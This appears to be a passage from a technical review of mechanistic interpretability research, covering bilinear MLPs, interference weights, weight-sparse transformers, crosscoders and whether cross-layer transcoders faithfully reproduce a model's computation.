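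Removing the low-curvature terms suppressed recitation of memorised passages. BalancedSubnet, an existing method that learns from examples of what to remove, did equally well on the passages it had targeted, but the curvature edit removed far more of the other memorised passages and did less damage to the model's general predictions. The edit also impaired arithmetic and factual recall, but largely spared logical reasoning and questions whose answers were in a supplied text. Merullo and colleagues infer that arithmetic and factual recall depend on specialised, narrowly used directions. The ranking separates directions by broad kinds of use, but does not yet explain how the model adds two numbers.

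### Layers that only multiply

An MLP is harder to read from its weights than an attention head because its non-linear function makes the effect of one input depend on all the others. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a layer whose only non-linear step is multiplication:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

output = P g(x)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Many current models use SwiGLU, which has the same form but passes one of the two factors through a curved function first. Without that function, neuron a computes

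g(x)ₐ = (wₐ · x)(vₐ · x) = Σᵢⱼ wₐᵢ vₐⱼ xᵢxⱼ

where wₐ and vₐ are the rows of W and V for that neuron. The layer is therefore a weighted sum of products of two inputs. Its weights form a three-dimensional table, or third-order tensor, with entries bₐᵢⱼ = wₐᵢvₐⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, one can replace bₐᵢⱼ and bₐⱼᵢ by their average, which makes each neuron's slice of the table a symmetric matrix.

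To find what drives a particular output, such as the score for the digit 5, one chooses the output direction u and adds up the slices according to how much each neuron writes along u. This produces a symmetric matrix Q. Its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … are at right angles, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are real numbers, so the output along u is

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

This is exactly what the layer computes, for any input. Each eigenvector contributes separately, with no products between different ones.

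For example, take an output that equals x₁x₂. Its matrix is

Q = [0 ½; ½ 0]

with eigenvalues +½ and −½ and eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The formula becomes

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, this is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. If x₂ is 0, the two terms cancel. A pair of equal and opposite eigenvalues can therefore indicate that the layer detects when two things are present together.

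Pearce and colleagues tried this on small classifiers of handwritten digits, where each eigenvector can be displayed as an image. For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors mostly respond to signs of another digit. In their earlier paper, they kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% in accuracy. The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

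Pearce and colleagues also used a puzzle with a known answer, in which a classifier should output "true" if an image resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. They trained a bilinear network on this task because their method does not work on the puzzle's original network. They found one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed the required similarity. The formula squares this similarity, so the picture and its negative get the same answer.

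The most direct demonstration involves a digit classifier trained without safeguards against overfitting. Its eigenvectors had large values at pixels near the border, which digits rarely reach. Without running the model, Pearce and colleagues used these values to design a pattern confined to those pixels. When they added the pattern to images, the classifier often misclassified them as the digit the researchers had chosen. A dictionary trained on ordinary images would probably not have represented these pixels.

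Analyzing a deep language model this way requires a choice of output directions, which Pearce and colleagues took from sparse autoencoders trained on text. One autoencoder feature, in a six-layer model of children's stories, is active on words like "not" and promotes positive words like "good". Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal and opposite, as they would be for the product x₁x₂. The layer roughly multiplies a signal for negation by a signal that a negative word is coming, and so reverses the expected sentiment. These two eigenvectors alone predict the feature's strength with a correlation of 0.76 when it is active.

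Pearce and colleagues picked this example by hand, but they also checked features in three language models and found that two eigenvectors usually gave a correlation above 0.75. But the result depends on the dictionary. In one test, training a sparse autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Two dictionaries with similar reconstruction error can therefore make the same weights appear simple or complicated.

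The method is also hard to extend to deeper networks, because the number of eigenvectors multiplies with each layer. One can treat each eigenvector as an output direction for the layer below and repeat the calculation, but with 300 dimensions this gives up to 300 eigenvectors per digit after one layer and 90,000 after two. The procedure also does not cover attention, and Pearce, Dooms and Rigg doubt that it alone will be useful for realistic models.

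Using bilinear layers instead of SwiGLU raises a language model's loss only slightly. In a six-layer model trained for a fixed time, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU. When the amount of data was fixed instead, SwiGLU reached 1.321. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, to bilinear layers. SwiGLU's curved function is z · sigmoid(βz), which becomes the straight line z/2 when β is 0. They lowered β to 0 over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy trained equally long without the change. The converted model is easier to analyse, but the small difference in loss does not show that it still uses the original's mechanisms.

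### Links between features that never meet

Removing the nonlinear function does not remove superposition. In the toy network with five features in two dimensions, the features form a pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. The network's effective weights are WᵀW. If the feature directions have length 1, the entries of this matrix are the cosines of the angles between them, so each feature has a weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two. Yet the task is to return every feature unchanged, which requires no links between different features.

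In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these unwanted links interference weights. They cause little trouble on ordinary data if the features they connect rarely occur together. But someone who reads the weights without running the model may mistake a strong link of −0.81 for part of a mechanism.

One can define interference by comparing each weight with the weight it would have in a larger network without superposition, or by asking whether removing the weight would make the loss worse. Size alone does not separate real weights from interference weights, because their sizes overlap in the more realistic of Olah and colleagues' toy networks. Olah and colleagues think safety research can probably ignore interference, but they are not fully convinced. Interference may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

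The same problem affects the dot products that link features in a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues call these global weights because they do not depend on the prompt. A transcoder with 10 million features can have up to 50 trillion global weights. In the 18-layer model, one feature promotes the names of games, but many of its strongest global weights link it to features with no clear connection to games.

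To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each link V by a measure of how often its two features are active together:

corrected link = V · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Here a_s and a_t are the strengths of the earlier and later features, and E is the average over a large body of text. If the two features are never active together, the corrected link is 0, however large V is. The correction made the list for the game feature much easier to understand. But a tiny V can get a high score if its features are often active together. The correction also handles suppression badly, because a feature that switches another one off will rarely be active at the same time.

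WeightLens labels transcoder features from their weights alone, so it doesn't rely on such statistics. This should work better for features that respond to particular words than for features that depend on context, because attention brings in different information for each text.

Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they looked only at features used for one narrow task. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the links between these features made sense. For 36 + 59, one path computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, while others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95.

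The path for the last digit goes through what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, such as one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". They show that some step of this kind is necessary. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers separately computes h(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c, so

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Therefore, no feature can detect all the sums of 5, and only those, directly from the two inputs. This follows from the form of the calculation and does not depend on which examples one tests.

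Interventions on the model mostly matched the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the tens digit. When they suppressed "ends in 9", the answer was 91, although by the same reasoning it should have been 92.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text, using a transcoder for its MLP. Writing out every link between tokens, positions, features and outputs produces about 331 million weights. For each weight, they measured effectiveness (how much removing it would change the model's predictions) and helpfulness (how much removing it would raise the loss).

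For example, to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct link from "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this link has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. Sorting the links by effectiveness instead of by size puts "T" and "E" at the top, and both are plausible continuations.

A large weight can also be misleading when another weight cancels its effect. For example, one feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from token positions. Position information also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant value. The feature therefore depends much less on position than its largest weights suggest.

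Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. That still leaves about 50 million weights, roughly 17 times the model's parameter count. In a random sample, almost half of the weights were helpful on average. Filtering out interference is therefore not enough to make even this small model readable. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that others, such as parts of speech, might need far fewer links.

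### Training models with few connections

One can also train a model so that most of its weights are zero from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model is less able to spread a concept over many neurons. Leo Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that this is a simple way to guarantee sparse interactions without interference weights.

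Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could keep the loss at a fixed low level with all other units held at their average values. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar overall loss. Removing only the units in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

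One circuit, with 12 units and nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

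The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues hope that someone could find it without examples of the task. They expect that it would be difficult to trace another circuit this way, one that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, because its main components have 283 connections.

The bracket circuit does let us predict how the model will handle unfamiliar inputs. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and another head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. The model should therefore omit the second closing bracket when a nested list is very long. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full model, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

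A small circuit can still misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits do not reflect what the full model computes. A search for the smallest set of units that solves a task may find a computation that the full model does not use. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that holding units at their averages is an imperfect test. Their bracket prediction is stronger evidence because it held in the full model.

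Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights without choosing a task first. They set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. They tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it didn't. The rule passed only if the first restoration undid at least 75% of the damage and the second undid at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of all positions and keep working on new text.

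| Model | Weights | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' model, Python code | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori's model, simple stories | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori's model, simple stories | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, general text | Dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Some of the rules for when a weight matters are very simple. For example, one weight in the Python model matters on the words "import" and "from". A neuron that seemed to detect numbers had separate input weights for numbers with one, two and three digits. But the rules don't describe what a weight computes, and most non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule.

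The biggest drawback of sparse training is the extra computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models.

Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps, or bridges, that translate activations between the two at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed the unit that represents the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a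 weaker effect. They suggest saving computation by training these sparse models only on narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

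## Do features span several layers?

Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are built on the assumption that a model spreads some of its features over several layers. This can mean three things. Activity at different layers may simply be correlated, so that one unit can predict all of it. A feature may persist, meaning that one layer writes it and the residual stream carries it onwards. Or several layers may compute a feature jointly, each adding a part. Shi and colleagues also distinguish persistence from joint computation, and found no published limit on how many features a group of layers could hold jointly.

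Suppose a researcher measures a feature's strength in the residual stream after each of four layers, then measures again without the first layer's contribution to it.

| How the feature arises | Strength after layers 1–4 | Strength without layer 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 writes it, and it persists | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Layer 1 writes it, and later layers amplify it | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
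| Each layer computes a part from the same earlier information | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

The feature's activity is correlated across layers in every row, so a crosscoder could represent it with a single unit. Distinguishing amplification from joint computation requires an intervention.

### The 2024 crosscoder experiment

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 SAEs, each trained on one layer. They rescaled the activations so that every layer counted about equally, and used the same sparsity penalty for both methods.

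With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty, summed over layers) than the SAEs. But a crosscoder with 10,000 features takes as much computation to train as 18 SAEs with 10,000 features each. For large training runs, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

The crosscoder's biggest advantage was in describing the whole model at once. It needed far fewer active units in total than the SAEs for a given reconstruction error, because one crosscoder feature can replace the copies in many SAEs. Grouping similar SAE features after training might give the same saving, but Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult because SAE training is partly random.

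They conclude that there is a lot of linearly correlated structure across layers. Some of it is inevitable because features persist in the residual stream, so a crosscoder could beat the SAEs even if every feature came from a single layer. The experiment is good evidence for this correlation, but persistence is enough to explain it.

McDougall and colleagues saw similar duplication in Gemma 3. When they combined SAEs from different layers to initialize a crosscoder, they kept picking features that represented roughly the same concept. They solved this by skipping any feature that closely matched one they had already chosen. During further training, the crosscoder's directions stayed fairly close to those of the original SAEs. This suggests that the SAEs had already found most of what the crosscoder needed, although the directions may also have stayed close because training started from them.

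A shared dictionary can also fit some layers much better than others. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a crosscoder with 1,536 features for a small model trained on children's stories. The crosscoder's reconstructions recovered over 90% of the loss in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

### How features change from layer to layer

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen crosscoder features. A feature's decoder norm at a layer is the length of its decoder vector for that layer. For most features, the norm peaked at one layer and declined on either side. Some norms declined abruptly, but many declined gradually and were still substantial at most layers.

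The directions of these vectors were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even where the norm stayed high. If a feature merely persisted, its direction would stay the same, so Lindsey and colleagues infer that the residual stream does not just passively relay these features. A second crosscoder, trained on the stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output, gave similar evidence, since features that it found in both places often had quite different directions in each. The MLP seems to pass many features on without any non-linear change, but along a new direction.

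This drift is evidence against pure persistence, but it doesn't show that several layers compute the feature, because a later layer may only re-encode a finished one. Some of the drift may also come from other information. For example, if a later layer adds "French" whenever "Paris" is present, the crosscoder can include that addition in the direction of its "Paris" feature.

Lindsey and colleagues tried crosscoders whose features covered different numbers of neighbouring layers, and the loss improved at a roughly constant rate from one layer to all 18. If features typically spanned about five layers, a crosscoder whose features covered five should have done nearly as well as one that covered all 18.

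The causal version, whose features read from one layer and never write to earlier ones, needed three to four times as many features to match the full crosscoder. But the full crosscoder has an easier task, because it can read a late layer to reconstruct that same layer, and its features can also help reconstruct earlier layers. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that features have to be read from several layers.

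The gradual rise in decoder norms is what we would expect if several layers built a feature together. Lindsey and colleagues caution that one layer could instead produce the feature and the next layer amplify it. They say that distinguishing these possibilities would ideally require analyzing the circuit.

### Which layers make a feature active

Decoder norms describe what a feature writes, not what makes it active. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measure the two separately:

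norm coherence = (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_L) / (largest N)

functional coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_L) / (largest S)

N₁ is the feature's decoder norm at layer 1. S₁ is the average proportional change in the feature's strength when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of the activations from layer 1. Both measures range from 1, when only one layer contributes, to L, when all L layers contribute equally. For example, if zeroing one of eight layers changes a feature's strength by 80% and zeroing any other changes it by 10%, the functional coherence is (0.8 + 7 × 0.1) / 0.8, or about 1.9.

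Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of four language models. In Pythia-410M, the features wrote to all eight layers about equally (average norm coherence above 7 out of 8), but their activity depended mainly on one or two layers (average functional coherence about 2).

This is a serious problem for arguments that use decoder norms to show that a feature draws on many layers, but it doesn't show that the model's own features are local. The crosscoder can read a feature from one layer even when the feature spans eight. If the feature persists through all eight, the crosscoder can use whichever layer shows it most clearly. If the eight layers build it jointly, the residual stream after the last one contains the complete feature. The test changes only the crosscoder's input, not the model, so it cannot reveal which layers computed the feature.

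Demou and colleagues then changed the crosscoder in two ways. An ordinary crosscoder has a separate encoder matrix for each layer, and nothing ties a feature's direction at one layer to its direction at the next. The fmxcoder calculates the weight for stream dimension j, feature i and layer ℓ from three small matrices:

weight = trace(A_j B_i C_ℓ)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Feature i uses the same matrix B_i at every layer, and all features share the same eight layer matrices C_ℓ, so a feature's directions at different layers are related. The decoder works the same way. In the main experiments, Demou and colleagues sized these matrices so that the total number of parameters matched an ordinary crosscoder's.

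The other change is masking, which gives each layer's activations a 5% chance of being replaced by zeros during training, independently for every token. The crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. A feature that reads from only one layer is lost whenever that layer is masked, but one that reads from several can survive.

Together, the two changes roughly doubled functional coherence, to about 4. Factorising the weights without masking left it near 2. To test how useful the features were, Demou and colleagues took the best feature for each of six text classification tasks and calculated its F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

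| Model | SAE | Ordinary crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The factorised version without masking did best on every model, even though its features depended mainly on about two layers. Masking made the features draw on more layers but lowered the score by 5 to 9 points. The improvement in classification therefore comes from tying the weights rather than from drawing on more layers. Both versions had roughly 25–50% lower reconstruction error than the ordinary crosscoder.

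The ordinary crosscoder's poor results against SAEs don't contradict the 2024 experiment. In this comparison, the crosscoder had to cover eight layers with as many features as an SAE used for one, whereas Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with a set of SAEs that had the same total number of features.

In another test, a language model judged whether the tokens that activated each feature shared a meaning. It found 3 to 13 times as many such features in the factorised and masked version as in the ordinary crosscoder. A feature for US states and cities had high functional coherence, while a digit detector had low coherence. But the test did not include the version without masking, so the gain may again come mostly from the tied weights. All the main results also come from a single training run per model and design.

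### Cross-layer transcoders and the layers they predict

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) predicts MLP outputs, which contain only what each MLP adds to the residual stream. A feature's persistence in the stream therefore cannot by itself explain why it helps predict several of these outputs. Even so, a CLT feature can write to more layers than anything in the model that resembles it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures what share of each feature's squared decoder norm goes to layers after the one it reads, in open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. For most features, the share is more than 80%. In late layers, it is still about half for a group of features that read nearly the same direction as one of the model's neurons, although a neuron writes only to its own layer's MLP output.

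A real neuron writes only to the output of its own MLP. When a CLT feature also writes to later layers, those writes must reflect what the later MLPs do on the same tokens. Those MLPs may be responding to the neuron, or independently to something that usually occurs alongside it. The correlation is enough for the CLT to learn the feature in either case.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a CLT for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base a fixed total of 360 active features per token, which could be divided unevenly among layers. An even split would be 10 per layer, but the CLT used 12 to 14 in most of layers 10 to 22 and fewer than one on average in the last layer, where features from earlier layers supplied much of the reconstruction. Compared with an even split, reconstruction improved in the first 27 layers and got worse in the last nine.

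Earlier features can therefore predict part of what the last MLPs write, but this does not show that earlier layers compute it, since the real MLP in layer 36 still computes its output from its own input. The selection rule also favours early features, because it ranks features by the total length of the vectors they write, and early features can write to more layers.

CLTs were not clearly better than per-layer transcoders at replacing the MLPs of a 12-layer image classifier, which suggests that features spanning several layers aren't essential for imitating the model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* compares the two methods on three datasets. On one of them, the original model classified 80.4% of the images correctly. Replacing every MLP at every position lowered accuracy to 70.1% with per-layer transcoders and 68.9% with the CLT. Replacing them only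 at the class token, the position whose final value determines the classification, gave 80.5% and 80.9%, respectively. The other two datasets showed the same pattern.

The CLT did almost no better than the per-layer transcoders, even though it could use features from all 12 layers to predict the last MLP's output. Both designs had 128 active features per token in each layer. This is evidence that shared features aren't needed to reproduce this classifier's answers. However, a per-layer transcoder can represent one persistent or jointly computed feature as several separate copies and still get the same answer.

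The same paper traces each predicted MLP output back to the layers that supplied it. Most of the prediction came from features of the same layer at positions that represent parts of the image, but from many layers at the class token. Keeping only the four largest contributions to the last layer's prediction preserved accuracy, at 80.6%, while removing the largest one reduced it to 74.9%. These tests show which parts of the CLT's prediction matter, but they do not remove anything from the classifier's earlier layers, so they are evidence of correlation across layers and not of joint computation.

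### Whether later layers depend on earlier ones

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, test the original models without a dictionary. If g₁(x) and g₂(x) are what two successive layers add to a stream x, the second layer's dependence on the first is

g₂(x + g₁(x)) − g₂(x)

This is the difference between what the second layer writes with the first layer present and with the first layer skipped. In the table of four layers at the start of this section, the difference is 1 if the second layer amplifies the feature, and 0 if the feature merely persists or if both layers compute their parts independently.

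The theoretical case for cross-layer superposition requires this difference to be small, so that the two layers act almost like one wide layer. Kim and Lim measured the difference in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, dividing its length by the length of the second layer's normal output. For neighbouring layers, the average ratio rose from 0.30–0.43 at the earliest checkpoint to 0.52–0.80 at the end of training. These values are too large to treat neighbouring layers as independent, though the ratio can exceed 1 and so is not a share of the second layer's output.

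Kim and Lim extended the measure to groups of up to six adjacent layers by subtracting everything that smaller subsets of the group could explain. For six layers, the average rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.37–1.40. In all 35 combinations of model and group size, removing this shared component did more damage than removing a random vector of the same length. In the largest Pythia model, removing the component for three layers multiplied perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) by 809, while removing the random vector doubled it. The differences were much smaller in Amber-7B. For four layers, for example, removing the component multiplied perplexity by 1.1, compared with 1.04 for the random vector. A random vector is a fairly weak comparison, since it may mostly point in directions that the model barely uses.

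These results are the clearest evidence that layers work together, but the layers work in sequence, with later ones responding to what earlier ones wrote. That fits amplification and multi-step circuits better than a single feature built in parallel. Kim and Lim also found that pairs of layers with more similar representations tended to depend on each other less, in all seven models. So the similarity that lets a crosscoder use fewer features is a poor guide to where layers compute something together.

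Kim and Lim skipped whole layers and averaged the results, so they could still have missed particular features that several layers build in parallel. Finding one would require removing one layer's contribution to that feature and checking whether later layers still add theirs.

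## Do transcoders compute the way the model does?

Training does not require a transcoder to take the same steps as the MLP it replaces. The transcoder can memorise examples that the MLP handles with a general rule. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also skip steps that the model takes. Researchers have produced both faults in small networks with known mechanisms, but it is less clear how common these faults are in language models.

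### A feature for one repeated example

In August 2025, Olah demonstrated memorisation with a layer that computes absolute values. For each coordinate i of the input,

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The layer has two neurons per coordinate, so a faithful transcoder should have the same two features for each coordinate. In the training data, each coordinate is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A sparse transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these features.

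Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs identical, all equal to p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

p · ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature has a strength of 3 − 2 = 1 on p and writes p, which is the correct output. On (1, 0, 0, …) its strength is 0. The transcoder's features for the first three coordinates also stopped being active on p. The original layer has no special mechanism for p.

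The sparsity penalty explains this. The layer's own mechanism needs three active features on p, while the memorised solution needs only one. If p makes up 5% of the data, the transcoder saves an average of 0.1 active features per input by memorising p. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of how often p was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was.

The changed features give wrong values on other inputs. Suppose the one for the first coordinate computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2), and the next two follow the same pattern. All three are 0 on p, as intended, but on (1, 1, 0, …) they give 0.5, 0.5 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. If such inputs are rare in the training data, the average error hardly reveals the problem.

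Language models memorise some texts, and a transcoder should have a matching feature when they do. A narrow feature may therefore reflect memorisation by the model or only by the transcoder. The narrow features that Goodfire's CLT used for the greater-than task are ambiguous in this way. Goodfire thought these features looked more like lookups for special cases than the model's neurons did, but it had selected them using a single prompt about a war that began in 1711, which favours features specialised for that year.

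Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar problem with arithmetic. Other researchers have evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show lookup-table features. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders "shatter" the geometry, because transcoder training preserves information but not the shape in which the model stores it.

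A transcoder, which learns a layer's function, can find better features than an SAE, which reconstructs the layer's activations. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this in a transformer whose true features are known. The output directions of the transcoder's features had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true directions, against 0.465 for the SAE's. The paper's explanation is that an SAE can reconstruct activations from convenient directions that play no part in the mechanism, while a transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP does across many inputs. A cosine of 0.709 is still an angle of about 45 degrees, so the transcoder's features were far from exact.

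### Matching slopes as well as outputs

On p, the memorising transcoder has the right output but the wrong Jacobian. These are the slopes for the first three coordinates, using the values of λ and b from above:

original layer: [1 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1]

memorised feature: [1 1 1; 1 1 1; 1 1 1]

In the original layer, a slight increase in x₁ raises only y₁. In the transcoder it raises all three outputs.

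Olah argues that the Jacobian is a natural way to compare mechanisms. For a ReLU layer, it is a sum over the active neurons:

J = Σ (write direction)(read direction)ᵀ

This sum contains much of the information in the weights without their arbitrary details, such as the order of the neurons. Comparing it across inputs also shows which neurons are active together.

One can add the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

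L_J = ‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

In the example, six entries are wrong by 1, so L_J is 6. Computing every entry would be very expensive for a large layer, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and uses

‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

If the entries of v are independently 1 or −1, this equals L_J on average. In the example it is 12 for a quarter of the possible vectors and 4 for the rest, which averages to 6. With backpropagation, the usual method for finding slopes in training, this calculation takes little compute.

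Adding this term largely removed the memorised feature, although the features for the first three coordinates stayed slightly mixed. But a transcoder can match slopes using features that are only weakly active. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.9) has a strength of only 0.1 at x = 1, but a slope of 100. A penalty on the sum of strengths barely discourages such features. The tanh penalty works better because it comes closer to counting active features.

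Olah doesn't think a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly when the model uses superposition. Suppose a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other features. When only this feature is active, the Jacobian should have one large singular value for the feature and about nine small ones for the neurons' other uses. A transcoder that matched all ten would copy this interference along with the mechanism. Transcoders should therefore match the Jacobian more closely, but Olah has no rule for how closely.

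*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that in late layers of Gemma 3, the Jacobians of trained transcoders match the MLP's less well than those of the model's own neurons do, with cosine similarity 0.1–0.2 lower. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses formal verification, which proves limits on the error for a whole set of inputs instead of testing examples. It finds substantial differences between a model and its interpretable replacement in every layer, with larger ones in later layers. Penalising these differences during training reduced them by 90%. Getting tight limits without making the model less capable remains an open problem.

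### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has limited room to compute differently from the model, because it replaces one MLP at a time and has to predict that MLP's output after a single non-linear step. Olah compares this to sorting, where two algorithms whose memory had to match after every operation would probably be the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also has to predict every MLP's output, but it can predict a late MLP's output from features it computed many layers earlier.

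In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Lange and colleagues show what this freedom allows. They built a network with two MLP layers and set its weights by hand. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

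g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| Inputs | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b differ, c and d differ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a and b differ, c and d match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b match, c and d differ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a and b match, c and d match | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The residual stream keeps all nine values in separate directions, so there is no superposition. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 CLT features in each layer. Both methods reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The PLT for the second layer read only e, f, g and h, and was active only when the answer was true, like the original neuron.

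The CLT used eight features in the first layer as a lookup table and had no active features in the second. Four features each detected one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

It is easy to see how one step can be enough. The unit

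ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

equals 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Three similar units cover the other true combinations, and the sum of all four is i. A graph made from such units would show the answer coming directly from a, b, c and d, with no role for the XORs.

In the original network, the second layer depends entirely on the first, and removing the link between them makes i equal to 0 on every input. A feature that the two layers built in parallel would remain without this link, so the layers are not working in parallel and the CLT's single step is not a fair summary of them. Lange and colleagues recommend the same test for real models, which is to break the link between two layers for a particular feature and see whether the behaviour remains.

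### Why skipping steps is cheap

The CLT's sparsity penalty, λ · tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · zᵢ) for each feature, favours the lookup table because dᵢ concatenates the feature's decoder vectors for all layers. Concatenating N vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √N, so if a feature writes to nine layers with vectors of length 1, ‖dᵢ‖ is 3 rather than 9.

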